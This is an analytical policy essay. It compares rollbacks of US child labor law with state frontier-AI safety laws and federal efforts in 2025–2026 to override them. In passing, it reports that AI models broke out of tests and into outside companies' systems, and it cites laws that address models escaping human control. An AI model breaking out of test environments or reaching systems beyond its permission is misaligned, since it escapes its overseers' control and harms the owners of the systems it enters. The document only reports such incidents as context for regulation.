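The new standard was loosened temporarily during the Second World War. Many states lowered their minimum ages, and the secretary of labor allowed some fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds to work outside school hours where the rules would normally have forbidden it. The number of workers under eighteen rose from about one million at the start of the 1940s to nearly three million in 1944, then fell after the war. Inspections continued, and in the act's first five years inspectors found violations at 4,334 establishments.

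Congress has since extended the act to many more employers, including most restaurants and shops, but the rules for young workers have changed little. Traubert describes the current rules. Fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds may work only outside school hours, for up to three hours on a school day and eight on other days. During the school year they must stop by 7 p.m. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds may work unlimited hours, but not in seventeen kinds of hazardous work, such as coal mining and roofing.

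### State rollbacks since 2021

In September 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favors stronger labor laws, counted nineteen states that had weakened their rules on young workers since 2021 and nineteen that had strengthened them. Some did both. In 2023, for example, Arkansas stopped requiring work permits for children under sixteen and raised its penalties for violations.

The count of nineteen rollbacks somewhat overstates the retreat. Five of those states (Alaska, Michigan, New Mexico, North Carolina and Tennessee) are counted only because they relaxed rules on working with alcohol, and in New Mexico and North Carolina the change affected only people who were already eighteen. Many of the other laws cover matters that federal law does not regulate or regulates much less strictly. Economic Policy Institute's *More states have strengthened child labor laws than weakened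 them in 2024* (2024) makes this point about the hours of sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds. A few states, however, have set standards below the federal minimum.

| State and year | What the state now allows | Federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa, 2023 | Six-hour night shifts for 14-year-olds in the school year | Three hours on a school day, ending by 7 p.m. |
| West Virginia, 2024 | Apparently, any of the 17 hazardous kinds of work for youth apprentices | Limited exemptions in seven of the 17 |
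| Ohio, 2026 | Work until 9 p.m. at ages 14 and 15 in the school year, if there is no school the next day | 7 p.m. |
| Indiana, 2024 | Unlimited hours at ages 16 and 17 | No limit |
| Arkansas, 2023 | Work under 16 without a permit | No permit required |
| Nebraska, 2026 | A minimum wage of $13.50 at ages 14 and 15, against the usual $15 | $7.25 |

The first three laws conflict with the federal act, and the other three do not.

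Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, vetoed a broader version of his state's law in 2025, saying the 7 p.m. limit had "served us well". A state senator then attached a narrower version to a popular education bill, which DeWine signed, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Industry groups find a back door to weakening child labor protections*.

Traubert attributes the rollbacks partly to the labor shortage of the early 2020s and partly to the lower wages employers can pay young workers. The lobbyists behind the rollbacks have mostly represented restaurants, hotels, grocers and home builders. These businesses serve local customers and can't easily move to another state, so legislators are responding to employers they already have. The pressure was different in 1905, when cotton mills sold the same cloth in one national market.

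### How well the floor holds

A state law that falls below the federal floor gives an employer no defense. The Labor Department fined Iowa businesses that had followed the state's 2023 law. Traubert calls such statutes "zombie laws" because they remain on the books but nobody can safely rely on them. She thinks the states that pass them are betting that federal inspections will be rare.

An employer in Ohio might take that bet because the state lets employers pay workers under sixteen $7.25 an hour, against the usual state minimum of $11. A restaurant that keeps a fifteen-year-old until 9 p.m. on Fridays and Saturdays, instead of paying an adult for those four hours, saves $15 a week, or about $600 over a forty-week school year. In fiscal 2025 federal penalties for child labor came to $37.2 million for about 5,200 children, or roughly $7,000 a child, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional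 Research Service report. With an average fine of that size, the restaurant loses money on average only if its chance of being fined is higher than about one in twelve a year. The fine for two late evenings would probably be smaller than the average, which also covers dangerous work, so the chance would have to be higher still.

The Economic Policy Institute's *State lawmakers continued to weaken child labor protections in 2026* (2026) reports that the number of children whom federal investigators found working illegally rose from 1,012 in fiscal 2015 to 5,792 in 2023, fell to 4,030 in 2024 and rose again to 5,272 in 2025. These counts depend on how hard investigators looked, and the Department of Labor says that the increase up to 2024 partly reflects its own greater attention to the problem. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in September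 2026 that most of the employers cited had scheduled children to work longer or later than the law permits. Iowa and Ohio relaxed these limits on working hours.

The Economic Policy Institute says child labor enforcement has weakened under the second Trump administration, noting that the department publicized only three child labor cases between January 2025 and June 2026, against 26 in President Biden's last year. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, disagrees and cites higher penalties in low-wage industries as proof of aggressive enforcement. Child labor penalties rose from $15.1 million in fiscal 2024 to $37.2 million in 2025, and child labor cases rose from 736 to 976. But fiscal 2025 began in October 2024, so some of those cases must have started under Biden. Bloomberg Law's *Wage-Hour Penalties Surge by Millions as DOL Closes Fewer Cases* (2026) found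 that the division responsible completed fewer enforcement actions overall that year, and quoted lawyers who partly blamed staff cuts. The 2025 figures are too early to show the effect of those cuts.

Weaker state laws also make the federal one harder to enforce. Bloomberg Government's *DOL Child Labor Work Strained as Violations Rose, Report Says* (2025) reported that the Labor Department's inspector general listed differences between state and federal law among the obstacles investigators faced from 2019 to 2023, along with scarce resources and language barriers. Work permits, which federal law doesn't require, help enforcement by leaving a record of who employs children. Indiana abolished its remaining registration system in 2026, although the legislature's analysts had said this would hamper enforcement. In Wisconsin, whose governor vetoed a similar repeal, state officials found more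 than 1,600 violations by one Burger King franchisee in 2026, including 593 that concerned permits.

The federal standard could also weaken. Congress wrote the basic age of sixteen into the 1938 act, but left the working hours of fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds and the list of hazardous jobs to federal officials. The Labor Department can therefore relax much of the standard without a vote in Congress, as it did during the war, and the Economic Policy Institute reports that the Trump administration has proposed weakening the standard. State law would then matter more. West Virginia removed its own list of hazardous jobs in 2026, so young workers there have only the federal list, and those the federal act does not cover have none. Oregon's legislature instead provided that the state's limits on young workers' hours may never be looser than the federal limits of January 1, 2026, even if the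 federal government later relaxes its own.

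## State frontier-AI laws and whether states compete to weaken them, 2024–2026

If a state weakens its child labor law today, federal minimum standards still apply. AI safety has no comparable federal minimum, so what a frontier developer must do about catastrophic risks depends mainly on state law. By October 2026, three states had passed frontier-AI laws, starting with California, which succeeded on its second try.

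### California's veto and second attempt

Senate Bill 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to assess their risks, hire independent auditors every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, fines could have reached 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum fines would have been at least about $10 million and $30 million.

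Opponents said that only the largest companies could afford to comply, and that fear of liability would stop developers from sharing their models openly. Y Combinator, a firm that invests in startups, sent a letter against the bill that more than 140 startups signed. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, legislators had already narrowed the bill under pressure from technology companies and trade groups, dropping a clause that would have covered cheaper models if they could perform as well as the expensive ones.

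Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size rather than their use in high-risk settings, and warned that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also cited the risk of fragmented rules and the need to coordinate with the federal government. Industry lobbying had strengthened his first objection by helping to get the clause on cheaper models dropped.

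Senator Scott Wiener, the Democrat who wrote SB 1047, tried again in 2025 with Senate Bill 53. That July, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that frontier-AI bills in California, New York and Michigan all left out SB 1047's liability rules. SB 53 also had no audit requirement, gave developers 15 days to report most incidents and capped fines at $1 million per violation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) says industry lobbying weakened the bill. The state senate approved the final version 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

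SB 53 relies on rules that companies write for themselves. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it for not following its own framework. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

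A company could owe up to $1 million if its framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, and it then releases a model without that test. A company that promised only to consider outside testing would probably owe nothing, because the act requires developers to explain how they use outside testers but sets no minimum amount of testing.

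### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. The RAISE Act was stricter than SB 53 and would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the bill's text with California's or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

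Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her accompanying memorandum, she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments became law on March 27, 2026. They replaced most of the text with language from California's law and dropped the ban on risky releases. They also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to demand further disclosures.

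Illinois used the same template but made it stricter. The legislature passed Senate Bill 315 by a wide margin, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. It was the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

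The table compares the three laws. The California text comes from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York text from the New York State Senate's (2026) printing of the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois text from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
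| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | Same, without the whistleblower rules; also disclose owners and pay a share of the state's costs | Same as California; also disclose owners, pay a fee and hire a yearly independent auditor |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies |
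| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Owner disclosure January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |
| Deference to federal law | Officials may accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reports; the act gives way to federal preemption and to conflicting federal contracts | Officials may accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reports | Officials accept an equivalent federal rule in place of the act, but only if it also requires independent audits |

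Under all three laws, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents, but only larger companies can be fined for failing to report.

California's clause yielding to federal preemption adds nothing, because the Constitution already makes federal law prevail. The clauses that accept equivalent federal rules apply only if those rules are at least as demanding as the state's, so they would spare a company from reporting twice without lowering the standard. If Congress passed a disclosure law that did not require audits or preempt state law, a developer would still need the audit that Illinois requires.

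*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, listed only these three states as having frontier-AI laws in October 2026. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts had proposed similar bills, and Michigan's had a Republican sponsor, Representative Sarah Lightner. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats these bills and the three enacted laws as signs of an emerging consensus that developers should publish and follow safety frameworks.

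### California tightens its rules

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI audits. SB 813 sets criteria for organizations that check AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors by 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out audits that California law requires. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills because it thought a separate California system would further fragment AI rules. OpenAI supported both and urged Congress to set mandatory national standards.

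Newsom went further later that month, ordering state agencies to draw up new safety rules after a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems during testing. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November the state published the resulting recommendations, summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and be able to order the shutdown of a dangerous model. It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input, known as recursive self-improvement.

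The recommendations are not law, and Newsom's office had political reasons to contrast them with President Trump's approach. But they show that California was preparing to make its frontier-AI law stricter when 47 other states had none.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado is the main example of a state giving up an AI law. Its 2024 act aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", in which an AI system's output leads to decisions that disfavor certain people, and was not a frontier-AI safety law. It applied to companies that used such systems as well as those that built them. The legislature delayed the act in 2025, then repealed and replaced it in 2026. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a federal proposal still singled out the act in July, after the repeal.

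Doubts about the law itself seem to have mattered most. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) quotes Governor Jared Polis's warning that the act would create "a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI". Polis asked Congress to preempt such laws, including his own state's, and endorsed a federal moratorium. Thierer says legislators delayed the act because of its costs and confusing provisions. He opposes most state AI regulation, so his account of their motives may be biased, but Polis was a Democrat criticizing a law from his own state. Businesses would have borne the costs, and their complaints added to the governor's doubts. A lawsuit against the act may have hastened its repeal, but legislators were already backing away from the act in 2025.

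The repeal was a clear retreat, but the evidence that competition with other states caused it is weak. Polis's complaint that a patchwork of state laws could "deter competition in an open market" was about inconsistent rules across the country. Colorado could stop regulating without Congress, but he wanted Congress to stop the other states too.

The act nonetheless resembled a child labor law more than the frontier-AI laws do. It would have given a Denver employer that used AI to screen job applicants duties that a Wyoming employer did not have. Local businesses could say it put them at a disadvantage, as Ohio's glass manufacturers did when competitors in neighboring states could still hire boys. A frontier-AI law gives local companies much less reason to make that complaint.

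### What a developer would gain by moving

A state's child labor law bound only the mills inside its borders. New York's RAISE Act reaches further, covering frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A Texas company that offers its model to New Yorkers has the same duties as a company in Manhattan. Illinois's act applies the same test to its ownership disclosure requirement, and Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* interprets the whole act as using that test.

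California's act has no clause on location. The state would still need some legal connection to a company to enforce the act against it, but selling to Californians would normally provide one.

Suppose a developer has offices in San Francisco, trains its models in Illinois and sells access to them in every state. Moving its offices, its training or both to Texas would not change its duties to publish a framework and report incidents, because it would still sell access in the same states. Employees who moved to Texas could lose California's whistleblower protections, however, because those are part of the state's labor code, which courts generally presume to cover work done in California.

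To avoid the main duties under New York's law, the company would have to stop offering its models there as well as develop and run them elsewhere. California, New York and Illinois together have about 72 million people, roughly a fifth of the US population. A company with $500 million in revenue, all from American customers spread evenly across the states, would lose more than $100 million a year by leaving all three, over a hundred times California's maximum fine for a single violation. Staying would involve costs such as paperwork and, in Illinois, an auditor, but these would probably come nowhere near $100 million.

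The mill owners' main argument was that state child labor laws left their out-of-state competitors alone. A New York developer cannot make that complaint about the frontier-AI laws if it and a Texas competitor serve the same customers. These laws are closer to the state bans on prison-made goods in the 1930s, which applied wherever the prisoners had worked. The courts still have to settle whether the Constitution lets states reach this far.

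Location still matters for models that a company never releases. All three states require large developers to report on the risks of using models internally, because a model can cause harm inside a company before any customer sees it. But New York's act does not cover a model that is developed, run and used entirely outside New York, so a developer could keep its most advanced system exempt by keeping the system and its users out of the state. California's act contains no such limit, though the state's courts might not apply it to work done wholly elsewhere.

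California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would make location matter more, because it would restrict research rather than sales. If the cap applied only to research in California, a company could move the work to Nevada and keep selling the resulting models to Californians. To prevent this, California would have to ban the sale of models built with the capped methods, as the Keating-Owen Act barred goods made in factories that employed children. Such a ban would work only if California could find out how a company in Nevada had built its model.

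### Relocation, copying and the contest for investment

There is little evidence on whether developers have moved to escape these laws, and it is too early to expect much. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and New York's law and most of Illinois's have not taken effect. If a company left California, it would be hard to tell whether it left because of the law or because of taxes or housing costs. Historians have the same difficulty explaining why the Dwight mill chose Alabama.

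There is much better evidence that states copy one another. California's act and New York's both open with the finding that the state is "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", and then praise its universities in the same way. All three laws define a frontier model and a catastrophic risk almost identically. Copying lowered New York's standard, because the version its legislature first passed was stricter than California's. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, says the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

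New York's amendments are the closest frontier-AI example of a race to the bottom. Companies could point to a milder law in another large state and ask why New York needed something different. Hochul said in September 2025 that it was "hard when one state has a set of rules, another state does". But California already regulated the same companies, so New York was not trying to stop them from moving there. Matching California spared developers from having to follow two different sets of rules, but New Yorkers lost the ban on risky releases.

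Copying then helped Illinois raise the standard, because its legislators could take a text that developers already had to follow in California and add an audit to it. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said it was a chance for Illinois "to lead the nation", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. The NCLC had also hoped that states would raise their standards by copying its model bill, but few adopted its standards.

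Lawyers disagree about how uniform these laws are. Levi and colleagues call Illinois's act an addition to a patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. The second description is more accurate for publishing a framework and reporting incidents, because a company can write one framework for all three states and report every incident within 72 hours. A patchwork could develop in audit requirements, especially if California, Illinois and other states disagree about who may act as an auditor.

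Opponents of state AI laws also assume that strict states set the standard. Thierer told Congress that companies would have to meet "the most aggressive regulatory baseline", which would leave no room for states that wanted lighter rules. Child labor reformers complained of the opposite, that the laxest state held everyone back. If Thierer is right about AI, Congress has no race to the bottom to stop. He objects that a few large states regulate everyone, including people who can't vote there.

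States compete hard for data centers, and most offer tax breaks to attract them. But a state can offer tax breaks without weakening its safety law, and the frontier-AI laws give companies little reason to build in other states instead. A company that sells its models to people in Illinois is already subject to the Illinois act, so training a model there adds almost nothing to its legal duties.

Some states advertise lighter regulation. Thierer praises Montana's "right to compute" law, which protects people's access to computing power. The law may help attract data centers, much as southern towns once advertised that they had no labor laws, but it cannot excuse a developer in Montana from its duties under New York law. California has also tried to attract AI work, using public money. SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give more researchers access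 to the computing power AI work needs.

### The argument about China

Many opponents of state regulation say the competition that matters is between countries. Thierer told the House subcommittee that the United States needs a national framework to "square off against China", and that allowing a patchwork of state laws would be like the country shooting itself in the foot. Child labor reformers made the same argument about competition between states. But while Congress could regulate a mill in South Carolina, it cannot make foreign governments regulate their AI developers.

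However, if safety rules slow American companies down, a federal rule would slow them as much as a state rule of the same strength. The China argument therefore supports light regulation in general. It supports preemption only to the extent that having several state laws causes extra delay, and three laws that one framework can largely satisfy do not cause much.

Thierer's better argument for preemption is that state officials lack the technical knowledge and classified intelligence that federal officials can use to judge national security risks. This is a good reason for the federal government to test models for such risks, but a weaker reason to stop California from requiring a company to publish its safety plan, since the company does the technical work and can redact anything that would harm national security. Thierer also accepts that Congress might adopt "light-touch" rules, including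 new transparency requirements, and most of what the three states require now is transparency.

The existing laws also seem to place little burden on developers. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. California's government operations secretary, Nick Maduros, says that safety and innovation are "two sides of the same coin". This is plausible for incident reports, which could alert the government to a dangerous failure before other companies repeat it. It is less convincing as a general rule, since some safety measures plainly take time.

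State laws can also reach Chinese developers that do business in the United States. A Chinese company that offered a frontier model to New Yorkers would have the same duties as an American one if the model was large enough. Enforcing those duties would be much harder if the company had no American office and published its model for anyone to download. American companies would then bear compliance costs in their home market that a Chinese competitor could avoid, which is a weakness of state law. The federal government has more ways to respond, including import bans like the one on convict-made goods.

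The argument is strongest against the measures California is now considering. If California capped recursive self-improvement and China did not, American developers could fall behind in research as well as spend more on compliance. Supporters of a cap would have to show that the danger justified these disadvantages, or that other countries would accept similar limits.

### Where the child labor pattern holds

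In both periods, strict bills most often failed because companies with a lot at stake lobbied their own state's legislature or governor. Mill owners defeated North Carolina's 1905 bill largely through their influence in the state, and the technology industry weakened bills in California and New York that would have bound its competitors too.

The states that acted first also partly match the pattern in child labor law. California, where several of the leading developers have their headquarters, passed the first frontier-AI law, just as the leading textile states of New England were among the first to regulate children's factory work. In both cases, early laws required little new from the most reputable companies. Connecticut's 1813 law required schooling that its promoter already provided at his own mill, and SB 53 requires frameworks that the major developers had already published. Such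 laws can be useful because they stop a company from quietly abandoning a promise and bind competitors that never made one. But they are poor evidence that a state would pass a law the industry found expensive.

Enforcement could be a weakness again. Southern states once accepted a parent's sworn statement as proof of a child's age, and California lets a developer assess its own risks under a framework it wrote. Illinois's auditors are meant to address this problem, but they will mostly check whether a company followed its framework, not whether the framework was good enough.

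State legislatures now largely lack the fear of losing business to other states that held back southern legislatures on child labor. Colorado gave up a law that bound local businesses, but no state has repealed a frontier-AI law to win a company, as Alabama repealed its child labor law to win the Dwight mill. Developers' duties mostly depend on where their customers are, so a state that weakened its law would give developers little reason to move there. That would change if states began to regulate how companies conduct research inside their borders, because companies could move their laboratories to other states, as they could with mills.

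## Attempts to override state AI laws from Washington, 2025–2026

A developer that can't escape a state's AI law by moving can ask Congress to override it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state AI laws for ten years without replacing them. By November 2026 the leading proposals included a federal safety law, and members of Congress disagreed mainly about whether states should be free to go beyond it.

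### The moratorium of 2025

The House put the moratorium into the budget bill that contained President Trump's tax cuts. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority, so they did not need Democratic votes. But reconciliation covers only measures that affect federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state laws does not obviously affect either.

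Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, got around this by tying the moratorium to federal money for broadband networks. Only states that accepted a share of new broadband funding would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. As Bullock recounts, senators also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", cut it from ten years to five and exempted generally applicable laws, meaning those that treat AI like any other technology. A state could still have used its fraud law against the seller of a fake AI product, for example.

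Cruz negotiated the five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted her amendment 99–1 on July 1, 2025.

Opposition to overriding state laws was weaker than that vote suggests. Cruz himself voted for Blackburn's amendment after the deal collapsed, and within five months Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass an override.

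### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, Republicans were again circulating language to block the enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to add it to the annual defense bill, which few members of Congress want to vote against. But the defense bill, unlike the budget bill, needed 60 votes in the Senate, so the sponsors had to win over at least seven Democrats. They had not published their text by late November, and the final defense bill left the override out.

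Bullock predicted at the time that any new moratorium would have a realistic chance only if it came with a substantive federal AI policy. The 2026 bills supported that prediction.

On December 11, 2025, without waiting for Congress to act, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy of minimal regulation. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and to cut off states with such laws from part of a $42 billion broadband program. Other agencies had to consider whether they could withhold grants from those states unless the states agreed not to enforce their AI laws.

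The broadband condition revived Cruz's idea in a harsher form. Cruz would have attached a condition to new money for the states, whereas the order threatened to withhold money that Congress had already set aside for them on other terms. The president's power to impose such a condition is much more doubtful than Congress's.

The order also directed Trump's advisers to draft a federal law to override state AI laws. The draft could not override state laws on child safety, data centers or state governments' own use of AI. These exceptions applied only to the proposed law, not to the task force's lawsuits.

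The administration also pressed state legislators directly. Early in 2026 the White House told Republicans in Utah that it opposed the AI Transparency Act, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, much as California's law does, and child protection plans. Utah did not enact it. The legislature might have dropped the bill anyway, but the White House had given its Republican majority a reason to. The White House had much less influence over the Democrats who govern California, New York and Illinois. Franklin Roosevelt also had limited influence over the states in 1937, when his letters to governors failed to get the child labor amendment ratified.

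The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### A federal rule in exchange for an override

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its outline for a national AI law. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the administration wanted to override state AI laws that imposed "undue burdens". States would have kept their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, and their power over where companies could build data centers. But the White House wanted to bar them from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

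In *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, by contrast, the Supreme Court treated making cloth as a local matter. The White House's view is much closer to modern law, since *Darby* let Congress regulate work inside a factory. But Congress's power to regulate AI development doesn't settle whether states should have to stop regulating it.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of their Great American AI Act. It would have turned much of what California, New York and Illinois require into federal law. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, found that the draft's rules on safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports closely followed the state laws. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models.

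The draft's audit requirements were stricter than the states'. A large developer would have had to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year and every six months after that, while Illinois requires one audit a year. The draft gave developers more time to report incidents than New York and Illinois, which allow 72 hours. Developers would have had 15 days to report most incidents, as in California, including loss of control of a model when lives were not in immediate danger.

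The override and the federal audits would both have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. If the draft had become law on January 1, 2027, a large developer would have needed one audit by the start of 2028 and three more by July 2029. Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, would have been on hold. If Congress had done nothing, the federal audit rule would have expired on January 1, 2030, and Illinois could have started enforcing its own.

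*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, described the plan as a single standard with several enforcers. State attorneys general could have received the companies' confidential reports and sued under the federal law, so enforcement would not have depended entirely on a federal agency.

The draft would also have blocked some laws without replacing them. It would have suspended California's requirement that developers of any size publish summaries of their training data, while federal disclosure rules would have applied only to frontier developers. It would also have suspended part of a California law on marking AI-generated images, audio and video, and left a federal agency to write voluntary standards instead. Bullock had argued that an override should reach only as far as the federal rules that come with it, and on these two subjects the draft went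 further than that.

The line between developing a model and using it was also unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum thought that a state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but that a law forcing a company to change how it trained or tested a chatbot before release might not.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the draft. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called the override a "non-starter". The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft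 proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI safety rules, ran advertisements against Trahan.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more sponsors from each party. It narrowed the override to three subjects, all concerning catastrophic risks. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers to disclose information about those risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents.

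The word "new" could describe obligations that go beyond the federal ones, or obligations that a state adopts after the federal act passes. On the second reading, California's existing law would survive. The sponsors clearly did not intend that, since the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the clause. But judges often give more weight to a statute's words than to its sponsors' intentions, and the wording would invite a lawsuit.

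*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, leaves states more room than the June draft did. The three subjects do not include whistleblower protection, so California's rules on it would probably stand. They also do not clearly include a ban on releasing a dangerous model, like the one New York dropped from its law, or a cap on AI systems improving themselves, like the one California is considering. The bill would not expressly forbid such rules, but a court might still decide that they interfered with the federal system.

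The narrower override in the July bill, the FRONTIER Act, had no end date, whereas the June draft would have given states their power back after three years. The July bill was therefore worse for a state that wanted its own audit rule.

The federal duties in the July bill were stronger than any state's. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, rather than leaving companies to write their own rules. The secretary of commerce could halt the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A company that defied such an order could owe $10 million a day.

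Under the federal act, ordinary violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day, so a company that failed to publish its framework for thirty days could owe $30 million. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, although a court might count a long failure as more than one violation.

The bill would still have weakened some protections, because its definition of a large developer depends on spending as well as revenue. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years must publish a safety framework in California today. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would fall short of the $1 billion spending threshold, and California could no longer require a framework. Conversely, a startup with $60 million in revenue that had spent $1.5 billion on AI would have to publish a framework under the federal act but not under California law.

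The bill also left a larger gap, because the override would protect every AI developer while the federal duties would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. If a smaller model turned out to be able to help make a biological weapon, neither the states nor the federal act could make its developer report incidents. Governor Newsom had warned about smaller models when he vetoed California's first bill. The Commerce Department could raise the size thresholds by rule, but the office's summary mentions no power to lower them. For smaller developers, this part of the bill would work like the 2025 moratorium.

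Some critics of the June draft came to support the new bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its narrower override, in endorsements published by Capitol Releases. One of the bill's sponsors, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, defended it as a compromise that could "actually pass this Congress and get signed into law", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Congressman Jay Obernolte's office.

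The House referred the compromise bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September.

### Proposals that let states go further

By September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Over the summer, AI models had broken out of tests and into other companies' systems, which made the subject more urgent. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the chamber's recess until it passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026).

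Meanwhile, the Senate was working on its own framework. On September 16, a coalition of safety, consumer and family groups wrote to the Senate's leaders, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The coalition asked for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies, and for a strong federal floor that states could add to. It warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

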